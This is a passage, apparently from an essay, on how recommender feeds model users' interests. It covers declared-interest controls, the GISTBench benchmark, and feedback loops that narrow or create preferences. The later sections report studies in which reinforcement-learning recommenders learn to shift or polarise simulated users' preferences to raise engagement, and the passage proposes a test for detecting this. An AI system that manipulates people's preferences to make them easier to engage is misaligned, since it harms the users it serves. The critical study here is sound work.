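To find out which parts of the system produced this result, Guo and colleagues randomly assigned users to five groups. One kept the whole system, and each of the others lost one more part than the group before. The table lists the parts in the order the engineers removed them, and the resulting fall in same-day delivery of matching videos.

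| Part removed | Loss, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ranking boosts for added interests | 8.7 |
| Reserved top positions | 11.1 |
| Filtering of unwanted posts | No measurable change |
| Retrieval for declared interests | 13.7 |
| All of them | 33.5 |

Retrieval made the largest difference, which supports the earlier point that changing the ranking weights can't be enough alone. But the size of each difference depends on the order in which the engineers switched things off. If they had switched off retrieval first, fewer matching posts would have been left to boost, and the boosts might have seemed less important. Even with everything off, many people still received a matching video because the ordinary feed sometimes found one.

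Removing an interest works less well than adding one. Meta's normal filter blocks posts from certain clusters, but posts about a removed interest can still come from outside those clusters. When engineers also demoted posts that resembled the removed interest, 11.8% fewer of the removed interests reappeared on the same day, and 24% fewer after 28 days. These are relative changes, so they don't show how often removed interests come back.

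People's reactions to the matching posts are harder to interpret. Instagram users with at least one declared interest liked 11.55% of the recommended Reels that matched a declared interest and 9.90% of the others. They also gave the matching Reels 6.44 positive taps on the feedback controls for every negative one, compared with 2.95 for the others. But they spent 10% less time on each matching Reel and were 1.6 percentage points more likely to skip it within three seconds.

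Critics of engagement ranking could cite this as support, since a feed that ranked by viewing time alone would tend to push down the posts people most approved of. The figures show that the same set of posts can do better on likes and worse on viewing time. They don't show that declaring an interest caused either difference, because nobody assigned the posts at random. The matching Reels might have been shorter, or the reserved positions might have put some weak ones near the top. Someone who has just asked for painting videos may also like the first one just to get more of them.

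The recommendations might also have matched only the topic of a user's interest. If the restoration viewer had typed "watches", the system might have served unboxings, which the viewer would skip while still giving a like to the occasional restoration. That would produce more likes and less viewing time without any conflict between impulse and considered preference. The result also depends on the comparison, since the matching recommendations got 26% more viewing time than videos that people opened through Instagram's search.

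### When later behaviour contradicts an instruction

In October 2026 Facebook extended its own "Your Algorithm" so that people can use a chat box, in both the main feed and Reels, to describe what they want. Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, reports that Facebook may also ask people who tap "Interested" or "Not interested" what they liked or disliked about the post. Unlike a rating or a list of interests, these controls invite people to give a reason. The worried viewer could write that the video had frightened them and that they want to know whether a watchmaker can save the watch.

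Users may give a feed instructions and then behave as if they hadn't, a problem that surveys mostly avoid. In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, Trattner (2026) imagines someone who reads about a serious illness for two weeks while a friend waits for test results. The results are reassuring and the reader moves on, but the feed keeps showing content about the illness. If the reader removes the topic and then opens one more article about it, should the topic come back?

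Once someone removes an interest from CLEAR's list, later behaviour can't restore it. But the list is only one influence on the feed. Trattner notes that Meta combines people's instructions with its existing signals, and the ordinary ranking model continues to learn from every click. Suppose the restoration viewer removes "watch industry disputes" and then replies to one that a friend has sent. The interest stays off the list, but the reply might still cause a post about the price of luxury handbag repairs to rank highly if the filter doesn't classify it as the same kind of dispute.

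There is a case for letting behaviour override users' instructions. People forget the instructions they have given, and someone who banned cookery videos during a diet may be delighted to see them a year later. Giving instructions an expiry date partly solves this problem. Threads, Meta's text-based network, lets people make requests to the algorithm in a public post that begins "Dear Algo". Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) recommends this for temporary interests, such as wanting more posts about a basketball game while it is being played. The requests last three days, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*.

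Trattner proposes that a pause or removal should hold for its stated duration unless the user deliberately changes it, while a milder "show less" could adapt to behaviour. This seems the better default. Users can find an outdated instruction on the list and delete it, but if the system quietly overrides an instruction, they see unwanted posts and cannot tell whether the control failed, expired or never applied to those posts.

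The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems and how users can influence them. The largest platforms must also offer an option that doesn't use profiling. Guidelines from 2025 on protecting minors go further and recommend feedback controls with lasting effects, but platforms don't have to follow them.

### Are stated interests too incomplete to use?

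Defenders of behaviour can object that people's accounts of their interests leave out most of what they go on to choose. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, tested this on a mobile news app, using six months of records up to the end of June 2026. For 698 users, Park compared the news categories they had selected in their profiles with the three categories they clicked most, or fewer if they had clicked on fewer. The measure was

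overlap = number of categories in both sets / number of categories in either set

An overlap of 1 means the two sets are identical, and 0 means they have nothing in common. The average was 0.228, compared with 0.161 when people's stated interests were randomly swapped, so the profiles contained some personal information, but not much. The category a person clicked most was among their stated interests in 77.2% of cases, but this was also true in 61.5% of cases after swapping.

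The app's recommendations didn't account for most of the reading either. Only 11.3% of the clicks that Park could check were on articles recommended to the user that day, and 65.4% of all clicks came through headline sections. Clicks were also more concentrated than recommendations, with the largest category making up 69% of clicks and 37% of recommended articles. Part of this gap arises because people click on far fewer articles than the app lists, and small samples tend to look less varied. But when Park compared equal numbers of clicks and recommendations for users with enough records, the clicks were still somewhat more concentrated.

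The overlap figure makes stated interests look worse than they are, because it penalises long lists. Somebody who selected ten categories and read only three of them would score 0.3 at most, even though every article they opened fitted their stated interests. Many users had also clicked very little, which makes their top categories unreliable; among those with at least ten clicks, the average overlap was 0.310. The app kept only the current version of each profile, so some people may have changed their selections after the clicks that Park compared them with.

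A supporter of asking users can also question whether clicks are the right standard. During a disaster, people open one story after another about it without wanting a feed full of disasters the following month. A profile that doesn't predict those clicks may still describe their lasting interests correctly. Park's data can't show whether this is the case, because a click records only that someone opened an article, not whether they read it or were glad they had.

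The more practical reply is that a feed can use both kinds of evidence. Park's users picked from a fixed set of categories, whereas CLEAR infers interests from behaviour and asks people to correct the result. Recognising an interest on a list is easier than thinking of it unprompted, and the other signals still cover interests the list leaves out.

This works only for people who look at the list. Instagram tested "Your Algorithm" on Reels in October 2025, then extended it to its Explore page in April 2026 and later to the main feed. Social Media Today, reporting on the last step, predicted that people wouldn't use it. Surveys reach people who never open the settings, though most don't answer. Even willing users find some interests hard to declare. "Patient repair" can appear on the restoration viewer's list only if a language model proposes it or the viewer thinks of typing it. Someone who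 has watched such videos for years may never have noticed what they have in common.

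## How to tell an interest model from a finer topic model

If the restoration viewer has never noticed what the videos have in common, asking them won't show whether a feed has found it, so the evidence has to come from the feed's predictions. A topic model, however fine its topics, predicts from what a post is about, while an interest model predicts from what draws the person to it. Their predictions differ for posts whose topic is a poor guide to their appeal, such as the showroom tour of luxury watches and the bookbinder's atlas.

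### Why predicting the next post doesn't settle it

Engineers usually test a recommender by hiding the last few things each person chose and counting how many of them the model recommends. Suppose that 95 of the viewer's next 100 videos are about watches or pans and five are about other topics. A topic model finds 40% of the 95 and none of the five, for a total of 38. A model of the viewer's interest in patient repair finds 38% of the 95 and 30% of the five, for a total of 37.6. The topic model scores higher even though it found none of the videos on new topics.

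Researchers who predict shopping baskets face a similar problem. *A Next Basket Recommendation Reality Check* (2021) scores predictions separately for items a shopper has bought before and for new ones. *A Task-Centric Perspective on Recommendation Systems* (2025) warns that without this separation, the results may mostly reflect repeats, because picking from the few items a person already knows is much easier than picking from everything else. Accuracy on new items is typically low, according to *Are We Really Achieving Better Beyond-Accuracy Performance in Next Basket Recommendation?* (2024). But a new item can still belong to an old topic. For example, a watch-unboxing video counts as new to a viewer who has seen many others but not that particular one.

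*When LLM-Inferred User Context Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation* (2026) divides viewers into groups instead of dividing items. It compares profiles that average the embeddings of everything a person has watched with profiles that a language model writes. The averages did better for habitual viewers, whose next choices resemble their earlier ones. For exploratory viewers, a written summary of the whole history did best when the system recommended ten titles. Which profile does better across all viewers therefore depends partly on how many of them are habitual. The written profiles were also biased towards popular titles, perhaps because language models train on more text about them. This bias could explain some of the written profiles' success with exploratory viewers.

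Even when a model predicts more detail, it is hard to tell whether it models interests or only finer topics. *ALPBench* (2026) gives language models real shopping histories from Kuaishou and has them predict the attributes of the item each person will probably buy next. But a shopper can keep buying things with the same attributes for many different reasons, so predicting the attributes doesn't identify the reason.

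### Checking an interest against its evidence

In *GISTBench*, a benchmark from Meta (Fostiropoulos, Azhar and colleagues, 2026), language models read a user's viewing history and list the user's interests instead of predicting the next item. The models must describe each interest in two to five words and cite the posts that support it. The benchmark checks whether each interest has enough evidence and whether its label is specific enough to identify that evidence.

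A separate language model acts as judge and first discards cited posts that are irrelevant to the interest. On the video data, the interest then needs one of the following:

- two explicit positive signals, such as likes, shares or saves
- three implicit positive signals, such as long views
- one explicit and two implicit signals

More than three skips among the cited posts disqualify it, or more than two explicit negatives, such as low ratings, in datasets that record them.

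The benchmark next sorts the interests into 325 categories, so that a model can't raise its score by listing "NBA trade rumors" and "NBA free agency news" separately. For each category c, it calculates the share of the model's interests that passed:

G(c) = interests in c that passed / interests the model listed in c

precision = Σ G(c) / number of categories the model listed

recall = Σ G(c) / number of categories in which any tested model had an interest that passed

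The main score, F1, combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the specificity test, the judge gets the interest's label and 50 posts. Up to five come from the evidence for that interest, and the rest come from a pool drawn from all users. The judge has to pick out the evidence posts and knows how many there are.

S(c) = evidence posts the judge picked / evidence posts it was looking for

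specificity = average of S(c) over categories where at least one interest passed

A judge choosing at random would find 10% of the evidence posts at most.

Here is an invented result for the restoration viewer:

| Interest | Category | Evidence | Passed? | Judge found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch restoration | DIY Restorations & Upscales | 2 likes | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| Cast-iron pan restoration | DIY Restorations & Upscales | 1 like, 1 long view | No | 1 of 2 |
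| Luxury wristwatches | Jewelry | 3 long views | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Italian cooking recipes | Food Recipes & Cooking Tips | 2 long views, 2 skips | No | Not counted |

The values of G are 0.5, 1 and 0, so precision is 1.5 / 3 = 0.5. If the tested models together found five supported categories for this viewer, recall is 1.5 / 5 = 0.3, and F1 is 0.375. Specificity is the average of 3/4 and 3/3, or 0.875.

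Fostiropoulos and colleagues tested eleven models. These are some of the median scores on their main dataset, in per cent:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.1 | 60.5 | 67.8 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5 | 67.8 | 53.5 | 59.7 | 81.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.4 | 43.9 | 56.5 | 79.0 |
| Claude 4.6 | 50.0 | 49.1 | 50.1 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63.6 | 38.4 | 47.8 | 83.6 |
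| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B | 54.9 | 28.8 | 37.3 | 78.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8 | 12.9 | 15.9 | 33.0 |

The models rank differently on other datasets. Claude 4.6 had the highest F1 on another set of short videos, at 66.9%, and GPT-5 had the highest on book ratings, at 70.0%. Most of the failed interests lacked enough positive evidence, which the researchers attribute to language models being poor at counting signals. Writing a specific label seems easier than supporting it with evidence. The 70B model, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, scored within a point of it on specificity but 19 points lower on F1.

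### Would "watches" pass?

A plain topic label can do well on this benchmark. Before choosing the other posts for the specificity test, the researchers remove any whose associated interests overlap with the user's own. If the label is "watches", the judge has to find a few watch videos among posts about subjects such as football and baking. "Patient repair" would pass as well, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two labels. The test does penalise labels as vague as "entertainment". If the 50 posts included watch unboxings and showroom tours, it would also penalise "watches" for a viewer who only likes watch restorations.

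The 325 categories are mostly topics, such as golf, trains and tattoos, though some are formats, including ASMR, vlogs and unboxing. "DIY Restorations & Upscales" happens to suit the restoration viewer, but no category fits someone who likes watching careful handwork, whether it is pasta making or bookbinding.

A more basic problem is that the main dataset doesn't contain any real person's history. To protect privacy, the researchers built each synthetic user by sampling from the combined histories of at least ten people with similar interests. A model can find topics that such a group shares, but it can't be right or wrong about a person's reasons, because the history doesn't belong to one person. The histories are also all text, so a model can't detect that a video is pleasantly quiet unless its description mentions this. Recall counts only the categories that some tested model found, so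 if none of them proposes "patient repair", none loses points for missing it.

Fostiropoulos and colleagues compared their benchmark's scores for eight models with a survey of 593 real users, who had reported their own interests. The benchmark and survey rankings of the models had a correlation of 0.67, where 1 means the same order. Much of this agreement comes from two small models that came last in both. Among the six larger models, the published scores imply a correlation of only about 0 to 0.2. The survey therefore supports using the benchmark to tell weak models from capable ones, but offers little support for how it ranks the capable ones.

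The benchmark is still useful for catching the invented interests that appear in written profiles. But like Google's user survey, it tests whether a label fits, not why the person watched. A test for the underlying interest needs posts on which a topic model and an interest model make different predictions. The next three tests are proposals, though researchers have run parts of them, mostly for other purposes.

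### Predicting appeal in a new topic

The tester picks a topic missing from a person's history and has the model predict which of two posts on that topic the person will prefer. For the restoration viewer, the topic could be books, with one post showing a bookbinder mending an atlas and the other showing a tour of a rare-book shop. A model that has learned "patient repair" should pick the bookbinder post, while one that has learned only "watches" and "cookware" has no basis for choosing.

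The atlas might simply be the better video, though, and a model could choose it for everybody. The tester can correct for this by repeating the prediction with a random stranger's history:

personal transfer = share of pairs right with the person's own history − share right with a stranger's history

If the model gets 64% of pairs right with people's own histories and 58% with strangers', only the difference of six percentage points is evidence that it has learned something about the individual. This control is particularly important for language models. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) found that they favour certain kinds of post even when they have no information about the user. A post's topic explained 4.4% of the variation in what they recommended, its length 2.9% and its positive or negative tone 1.4%.

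Existing studies mostly test transfer from one medium to another. *Recommending Podcasts for Cold-Start Users Based on Music Listening and Taste* (2020) uses people's music to choose their first podcasts, and *Cross-Domain Recommendation Meets Large Language Models* (2024) uses a language model to rank films from a person's book ratings alone. Their designs would suit the proposed test, but changing the medium doesn't necessarily change the topic. A model doesn't need to capture what someone likes about war novels to predict that they will watch war films.

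### Keeping the topic and changing the style

The posts in a matched pair share one feature and differ in another. The table shows what three possible models of the restoration viewer predict. All three fit the videos the viewer has already watched.

| Video | "Watches and pans" | "Quiet hands at work" | "Patient repair" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet watch restoration | High | High | High |
| Watch restoration full of jokes | High | Low | High |
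| Quiet watch unboxing | High | High | Low |
| Quiet pasta-making | Low | High | Low |
| Quiet atlas repair | Low | High | High |

Comparing the two watch restorations would show only whether quietness matters to the viewer. To find out whether repair matters, the tester would compare the quiet restoration with the quiet unboxing.

The cleanest version of this test would show each person one of two edits of the same footage, chosen at random. Seeing one edit would affect how a person responds to the other, so the tester has to compare groups. Suppose that among people the model predicts will prefer quiet videos, the quiet edit has a 70% completion rate and the edit with jokes has a 50% rate. Among everyone else, the rates are 62% and 60%. The gap is 20 points in the first group and 2 in the second, so the model has identified an 18-point difference in taste. If the gap were 20 points in both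 groups, the quiet edit would be better for everyone and the model would not have distinguished individual tastes.

*The effect of wording on message propagation* (2014) uses a natural version of the design. It compares tweets by the same author that link to the same page in different words, to see which wording gets more retweets overall. Sensory style also matters to audiences as a whole. *A Computational Model of Message Sensation Value in Short Video Multimodal Features* (2026) measures how strongly a video's sights and sounds stimulate viewers, and finds that engagement peaks at a middling level, 3.36 on its scale. Everyone may prefer moderate stimulation, or some people may want calm videos and others loud ones; either could produce that peak.

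Netflix has tested predictions of this kind for individuals. Each film or show in its catalogue has from four to more than forty promotional images. *Netflix Artwork Personalization via LLM Post-training* (Nam, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained to predict from a person's viewing history which image of a given title that person had responded to. On 5,000 new pairs of people and titles, the best version scored 5.21% above Netflix's existing system and random guessing scored 4.59% below it, so the model was about 10% better than guessing (1.0521 / 0.9541 ≈ 1.10). This score gives more credit for a correct choice among many images. In plain accuracy, the same model was about four times as good as guessing, and Nam and colleagues don't explain why the two measures differ so much.

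The result doesn't clearly show a taste for style, because the test didn't include a rule that always picks the image most people prefer, and such a rule could also beat guessing. In *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix*, Kong, Abbasi and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the most popular of a title's candidate videos from the videos' content, with no information about who was watching. Their best model was right 25.9 percentage points more often than guessing. The images may also differ in subject. For one title, Nam and colleagues imagine a choice between a warm family scene and an action scene, and a person's history of action films would predict that choice without any knowledge of style.

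Kong and colleagues also tested whether richer information about the previews that play as people browse would help personalise them. The existing system identified each preview only by number. Adding a description of the pictures raised a measure of streaming by 0.187%, and also adding sound and dialogue brought the gain to 0.193%. They think the extra information helps most when the pictures are ambiguous and the music or dialogue carries a comic or tense tone. It is plausible that mood has a separate influence in this way, but the two results differ by only 0.006 percentage points.

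Models of style can also end up learning topics. *Can you recommend content to creatives instead of final consumers?* (2022) describes an image marketplace where people who typed the same search, such as "sustainability", got different pictures according to their preferred visual style. One person's learned style involved wide angles, views from above and greenish colours. Another's included food, which is a topic, along with close-ups and people.

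### Taking the topic out

The third test removes all topic information from the model's input and measures how well it still predicts. There is a precedent in a method called DeepStyle. As *Learning Preferences and Demands in Visual Recommendation* (2019) explains, an item's category dominates the features that a neural network extracts from its picture. DeepStyle subtracts a vector for the category and treats the remainder as style:

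style vector = visual vector − category vector

It then learns people's preferences from the remainder with Bayesian Personalized Ranking.

On the earlier axes for watches, cookware and restoration, a watch restoration is (1, 0, 1) and a watch unboxing is (1, 0, 0), so the average watch video is (1, 0, 0.5). (DeepStyle learns its category vectors, but an average is enough for this example.) Subtracting the average leaves (0, 0, 0.5) for the restoration and (0, 0, −0.5) for the unboxing. If pan videos and chisel videos also divide evenly into restorations and reviews, every restoration ends up at (0, 0, 0.5) and every review at (0, 0, −0.5). The viewer has watched two restorations, so the chisel restoration scores 0.25 and the chisel review −0.25. The subtraction has removed the topics, so this difference can only come from the viewer's taste for restoration.

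The test's result depends on which labels count as topics. In Meta's list of categories, the watch and pan restorations could share the label "DIY Restorations & Upscales". Their average is (0.5, 0.5, 1), and subtracting it leaves nothing on the restoration axis. The viewer would then appear to have no interest beyond topic, because the label already covers their interest in restoration. A tester should repeat the test with coarse and fine labels and report both results.

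The largest of these studies to compare style with topic concerns films. Deldjoo, Quadrana and colleagues (2017), in *Using Mise-en-Scène Visual Features based on MPEG-7 and Deep Learning*, extracted colours, textures and other visual features from the trailers of 3,964 films. They used these to recommend films to 242,209 people and compared the results with recommendations based on genre or on tags that users had written. All versions also used other people's ratings. With ten recommendations per person, the results were:

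| Information about the films | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, texture and neural-network features | 0.177 | 0.106 |
| Colour and texture only | 0.117 | 0.135 |
| Genre | 0.090 | 0.111 |
| Tags | 0.048 | 0.069 |

The figures from Deldjoo and colleagues don't establish their suggestion that style influences people's opinions of films more than content does. The fullest set of visual features had almost twice the recall of genre but slightly lower precision. More importantly, nobody removed the genre information from the visual features, and the same group had already shown that such features can predict a film's genre accurately. Someone attracted by a dark trailer may just like horror. Comparing genre alone with genre plus visual features would show how much style adds.

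### Testing for a motive

Systems that claim to infer motives need a further test. *LLMAR* (2026) asks a language model for the "latent motives" behind a person's choices, but its example, a preference for science fiction with complex plots, is partly a genre. *M-LLM³REC* (2025) sorts motives under fixed headings such as functionality, aesthetics and sustainability. These headings cut across topics, but they have no obvious place for the fear of having ruined a grandfather's watch.

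Even a model that passed all three tests might not distinguish the worried viewer from the doubtful one, since both want more videos about vinegar and watches, perhaps in the same style. Different things would satisfy them, so another proposal is to predict how a person's behaviour changes after a particular post. A watchmaker's video explaining that a short soak does no lasting harm should end the worried viewer's interest in warnings about damaged watches, but have little effect on the person who enjoys watching rust come off. The tester would show the video to some people at random and check whether interest in the warnings falls most among those the model has labelled as worried.

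Such a test would need many people, because individual responses are so erratic. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025), a study of TikTok, found that information about a video's content modestly but consistently improved predictions of viewing, though a substantial part of people's behaviour remained unexplained. If one worried viewer watches another warning after hearing the watchmaker's answer, the model may have misread the motive, or the viewer may just have been slow to put the phone down.

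## How feeds shape the interests they measure

Tests of whether a model has found an underlying interest assume that the person had that interest before using the feed, which some researchers doubt. Suppose a viewer had never thought about old watches until an app showed someone repairing one. The viewer watched the video, so the app showed twenty more, and by the end the viewer knew what a balance wheel was and had opinions about polishing. The log now contains clear evidence of an interest in watch repair that the feed helped create.

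Such a log can come about in several ways. The feed may have narrowed what it showed while the viewer's tastes stayed the same. Exposure may have changed the tastes. Or creators may have made more repair videos because the feed rewarded them, which gave the viewer more to watch. A log of someone's behaviour is therefore partly a record of what the feed did. The viewer may still have a real interest, since a taste that a feed helped to create can be as real as one picked up in a grandfather's workshop.

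### Narrowing without any change in the person

Suppose a feed starts by giving watches and cookware half the posts each. The viewer clicks on 11% of the watch posts and 9% of the cookware posts, and these rates never change. After each round, the feed gives each topic the same share of posts as it had of the clicks:

next share of watches = (share × 0.11) / (share × 0.11 + (1 − share) × 0.09)

If the first round has 1,000 posts, the viewer clicks on 55 about watches and 45 about cookware, so watches get 55% of the second round. Each round multiplies the ratio of watch posts to cookware posts by 0.11 / 0.09, or about 1.22. After five rounds the ratio is 2.7 to 1, and watches have 73% of the feed. After ten rounds it is 7.4 to 1, and watches have 88%.

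The viewer still prefers watches only slightly. The feed mistakenly treats every click as new evidence of preference, although watches now get more clicks partly because it shows more of them. Watches make up 88% of the feed and receive 90% of the clicks, so anyone who looked only at the clicks would think the viewer was a watch enthusiast. Dividing the clicks on each kind of post by the number shown recovers the true click rates, 11% for watches and 9% for other posts.

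Correct estimates of the click rates don't prevent narrowing by themselves, though, because the outcome also depends on how the feed uses them to select posts. A feed that ranked posts by their chance of a click would put every watch post above every cookware post, and could fill the screen with watches from the start. A feed that divided its posts in proportion to the click rates would stay at 55% watches.

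One remedy is exploration, which means showing some posts regardless of their predicted success. Suppose the feed reserves a fixed share of its posts, ε, and splits them evenly between the two topics:

next share of watches = (1 − ε) × (watches' share of all clicks) + ε / 2

| Share reserved for exploration | Watches after 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 88% | 100% |
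| 10% | 67% | 75% | 79% |
| 20% | 63% | 66% | 67% |

Exploration stops the narrowing before cookware disappears, but even at 20% the feed ends up with twice as many watch posts as cookware posts. The platform loses few clicks here, as the viewer eventually clicks on 10.3% of posts, compared with 11% in a feed of only watch posts.

Boredom can have a similar effect. Suppose a topic's click rate falls by one percentage point for every ten points of the feed it gains, and rises by one point for every ten it loses. When watches fill 60% of the feed, both topics have a click rate of 10%, and the shares stop changing even without exploration. Real feeds also have rules against repetition, so the calculation shows how narrowing can happen but not how much to expect on any actual platform.

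### Training on clicks that the feed helped to cause

Algorithmic confounding occurs when a system learns from behaviour that its own recommendations influenced, without accounting for that influence. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated communities of 100 people whose preferences never changed. At each step, ten new items arrived and each person chose one item, based on how high the system ranked it and a fairly accurate idea of how much they would like it. The simulations compared four systems, which used popularity, item attributes, friends' choices or matrix factorisation, with one that ranked items at random and an "ideal" one that ranked them by people's true preferences.

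The researchers tested whether people's choices became more alike than their preferences justified. They paired each person with the most similar other person, according to the system, and measured the overlap between their choices with the formula that Park used for news categories. They then compared this with the same pair's overlap under the ideal system. When they trained each system only once, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal and then fell back. When they retrained at every step, the overlap rose above the ideal for every system except the random one, and it kept growing without a matching gain in how much people benefited from their choices. In a preliminary trial, weighting the training data to correct for confounding reduced the overlap and increased the benefit.

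If a feed showed everyone the same wide selection, people would become more alike without anyone's range narrowing. The simulation is therefore relevant to whether feeds make people's choices more uniform, but only indirectly to whether each person's feed narrows.

Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021), in *T-RECS*, rebuilt Chaney and colleagues' simulation from its published description, ran it 400 times for each system and got broadly similar results. But Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021), from the same research group, found in *Simulation as Experiment* that changing one line of code could reverse the conclusion. When they paired people by their true preferences instead of by the system's estimates, matrix factorisation and attribute-based filtering produced less overlap than the ideal system. The original pairing probably exaggerated the effect, because a system recommends similar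 items to people it considers similar. The pairing can't explain the whole effect, though, because Chaney and colleagues also found more overlap than under the ideal system when they paired people at random.

Winecoff and colleagues also compared four simulations of filter bubbles and found that the simulations defined the problem differently. One, by Aridor and colleagues, suggested that recommendations could stop each user's range from narrowing while making users more like one another. The phrase "recommenders homogenise users" doesn't make clear which of these effects a simulation found.

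In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) examined both effects by simulating two years of choices, starting from the real records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm. They tested eight recommenders, retrained monthly, and varied how often the simulated users took a recommended item, from never to always. They measured individual diversity by how evenly each user's consumption was spread over the items they had consumed.

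At the end of the two years, Last.fm users who followed more recommendations spread their listening more evenly than those who followed fewer, while the differences on Amazon were small. But individual diversity fell over time in every group, and Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent gain from following recommendations is an illusion.

Diversity also fell among simulated people who never took a recommendation, so the results don't support blaming the recommenders for the fall. A more likely cause is the simulation's rule for independent choices, which drew 40% of a person's options from what they already consumed most and another 40% from whatever was popular. The diversity measure also poorly reflects how many different things a person consumes, since someone who plays only two bands, equally often, counts as perfectly diverse.

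The results for whole communities are more concerning. With one of the recommenders, inequality in popularity between Amazon items rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody did, on a scale where 0 means all items are equally popular. The changes on Last.fm were much milder, so the same kind of loop can concentrate demand far more in one market than in another.

### How exposure can build a preference

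In all these simulations, the system influences what people choose but doesn't change how much they like it. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) argues that behaviour also creates preferences, so a person may come to like something because they have been doing it. If so, a click is evidence of an interest and also helps to create it.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, a theoretical study from DeepMind, examined where this could lead. In their simulation, a viewer's interest in an item is a number, μ, and the chance of a click is σ(μ), the same S-shaped function as in Bayesian Personalized Ranking. If the viewer clicks, μ rises by a small step δ. If the viewer sees the item and doesn't click, μ falls by δ. When δ is positive, the average change per showing is

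δ × (2σ(μ) − 1)

At μ = 0 the chance of a click is 50%, so interest doesn't change on average. At μ = 0.5 the chance is 62%, and interest rises by an average of about 0.24δ each time. At μ = 2 the average rise is about 0.76δ. A user's initial leaning, whether mild interest or mild dislike, therefore tends to grow stronger.

Jiang and colleagues prove that under fairly weak conditions, interest in an item that the system keeps showing will eventually drift arbitrarily far from where it began. The recommender only affects how fast this happens. In their simulations, a system with perfect information about users' current interests that served their favourites caused faster drift than systems that had to explore, and random recommendations caused the slowest drift. So modelling interests more accurately could make the problem worse. Exploration doesn't reliably help either, because it can reveal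 the items whose appeal grows fastest.

The only complete remedy in the model is to limit how often the system shows any item, which requires a steady supply of new ones. An item in the model can also be a whole category, so a video feed isn't necessarily safe just because it seldom repeats a video. A platform can't keep adding new categories as fast as it adds videos.

The proofs apply only if interest grows with exposure, which is plausible for some interests and clearly false for others. They don't apply, for example, if the fiftieth restoration video bores the viewer. The study didn't measure how real people respond to repetition.

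### Why a system might gain from changing people

This kind of drift can occur even when the system has no incentive to cause it. Reinforcement learning may add such an incentive, because it trains a system by trial and error to maximise its total reward over a long series of actions. If the reward is engagement, the system may gain by changing people's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy.

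Suppose the restoration viewer clicks on 10% of repair posts and 5% of posts about watch-price quarrels, but after seeing 100 quarrel posts would get drawn in and click on 20% of any further ones. Over the next 100 posts, repair gets ten clicks and quarrels get five, so a system that maximises clicks over only those 100 posts shows repair. Over 500 posts, repair gets 50 clicks and quarrels get 5 + 400 × 0.20 = 85. A system that maximises the total gets more clicks by changing the viewer's interests whenever it can expect to show more than 150 posts.

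Nobody has to intend this, and the system needs no concept of a preference. But the argument does need several conditions to hold:

- The system must optimise engagement over a period long enough to repay the early loss.
- Exposure must change what people respond to, and the change must last.
- Some preferences must produce more engagement than others, perhaps because more posts satisfy them or because people who hold them behave more predictably.
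- The system must have enough data, or a good enough simulation of its users, to discover the strategy.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) analysed the causal structure behind this incentive in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. They argue that any realistic model has to include opinions and interests that the records don't capture, because people with identical records can have different motives, as with the vinegar video. Recommendations can change these opinions and interests as well as respond to them. In their simulation, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm consistently learned to polarise its artificial users early on, which made its later recommendations more successful.

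*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a recommender that optimized for long-term engagement with one that optimized only for immediate engagement. The users were also simulated, so the researchers could score the same choices against different sets of preferences. In the table, higher numbers mean the items users chose suited those preferences better.

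| Preferences used for scoring | Short-horizon system | Long-horizon system | Long-horizon system with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the person had at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those the person started with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those the person would have developed with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got the most engagement, but people ended up choosing things that had no value to them by their original preferences. Adding a penalty for changing people's preferences cut engagement by about 30%. The penalised system's high scores in the lower two rows are unsurprising, since the researchers had trained it on those measures. The short-horizon system had no incentive to shift people's preferences but still did so, though less than the long-horizon system.

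Carroll and colleagues deliberately designed their simulation so that a system could increase engagement by changing users' preferences. The simulated users chose more consistently when they had certain preferences, which made them easier to engage. The experiment shows that a system can find and exploit such an opportunity, but it does not show that one exists with real users.

Neither study provides direct evidence that deployed feeds do this. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. They also cited work at YouTube and Meta in which reinforcement learning substantially improved performance, so the method is in use. But a long-horizon system could raise engagement by matching people's existing interests better. The finding that X's algorithmic feed shifted some political opinions isn't direct evidence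 either, because a feed can change people without having learned to do so to raise engagement.

X's ranking formula is based on predicted responses to the post at hand, which puts little pressure on the model itself to plan ahead. The company's engineers could still create a similar pressure by repeatedly testing new weights and choosing those that keep people coming back longest. This may lead them to select weights that work by changing people's interests.

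A platform could test whether ranking changes users' interests by randomly assigning them to short-horizon or long-horizon ranking for several months, then showing everyone the same varied feed. If the long-horizon group's responses to that feed had become narrower and more predictable than the other group's, the ranking would have changed how users respond as well as which posts they saw. If both groups responded alike, any extra engagement under long-horizon ranking would more likely have come from matching posts better to the interests users already had.

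### Creators learn what ranking rewards

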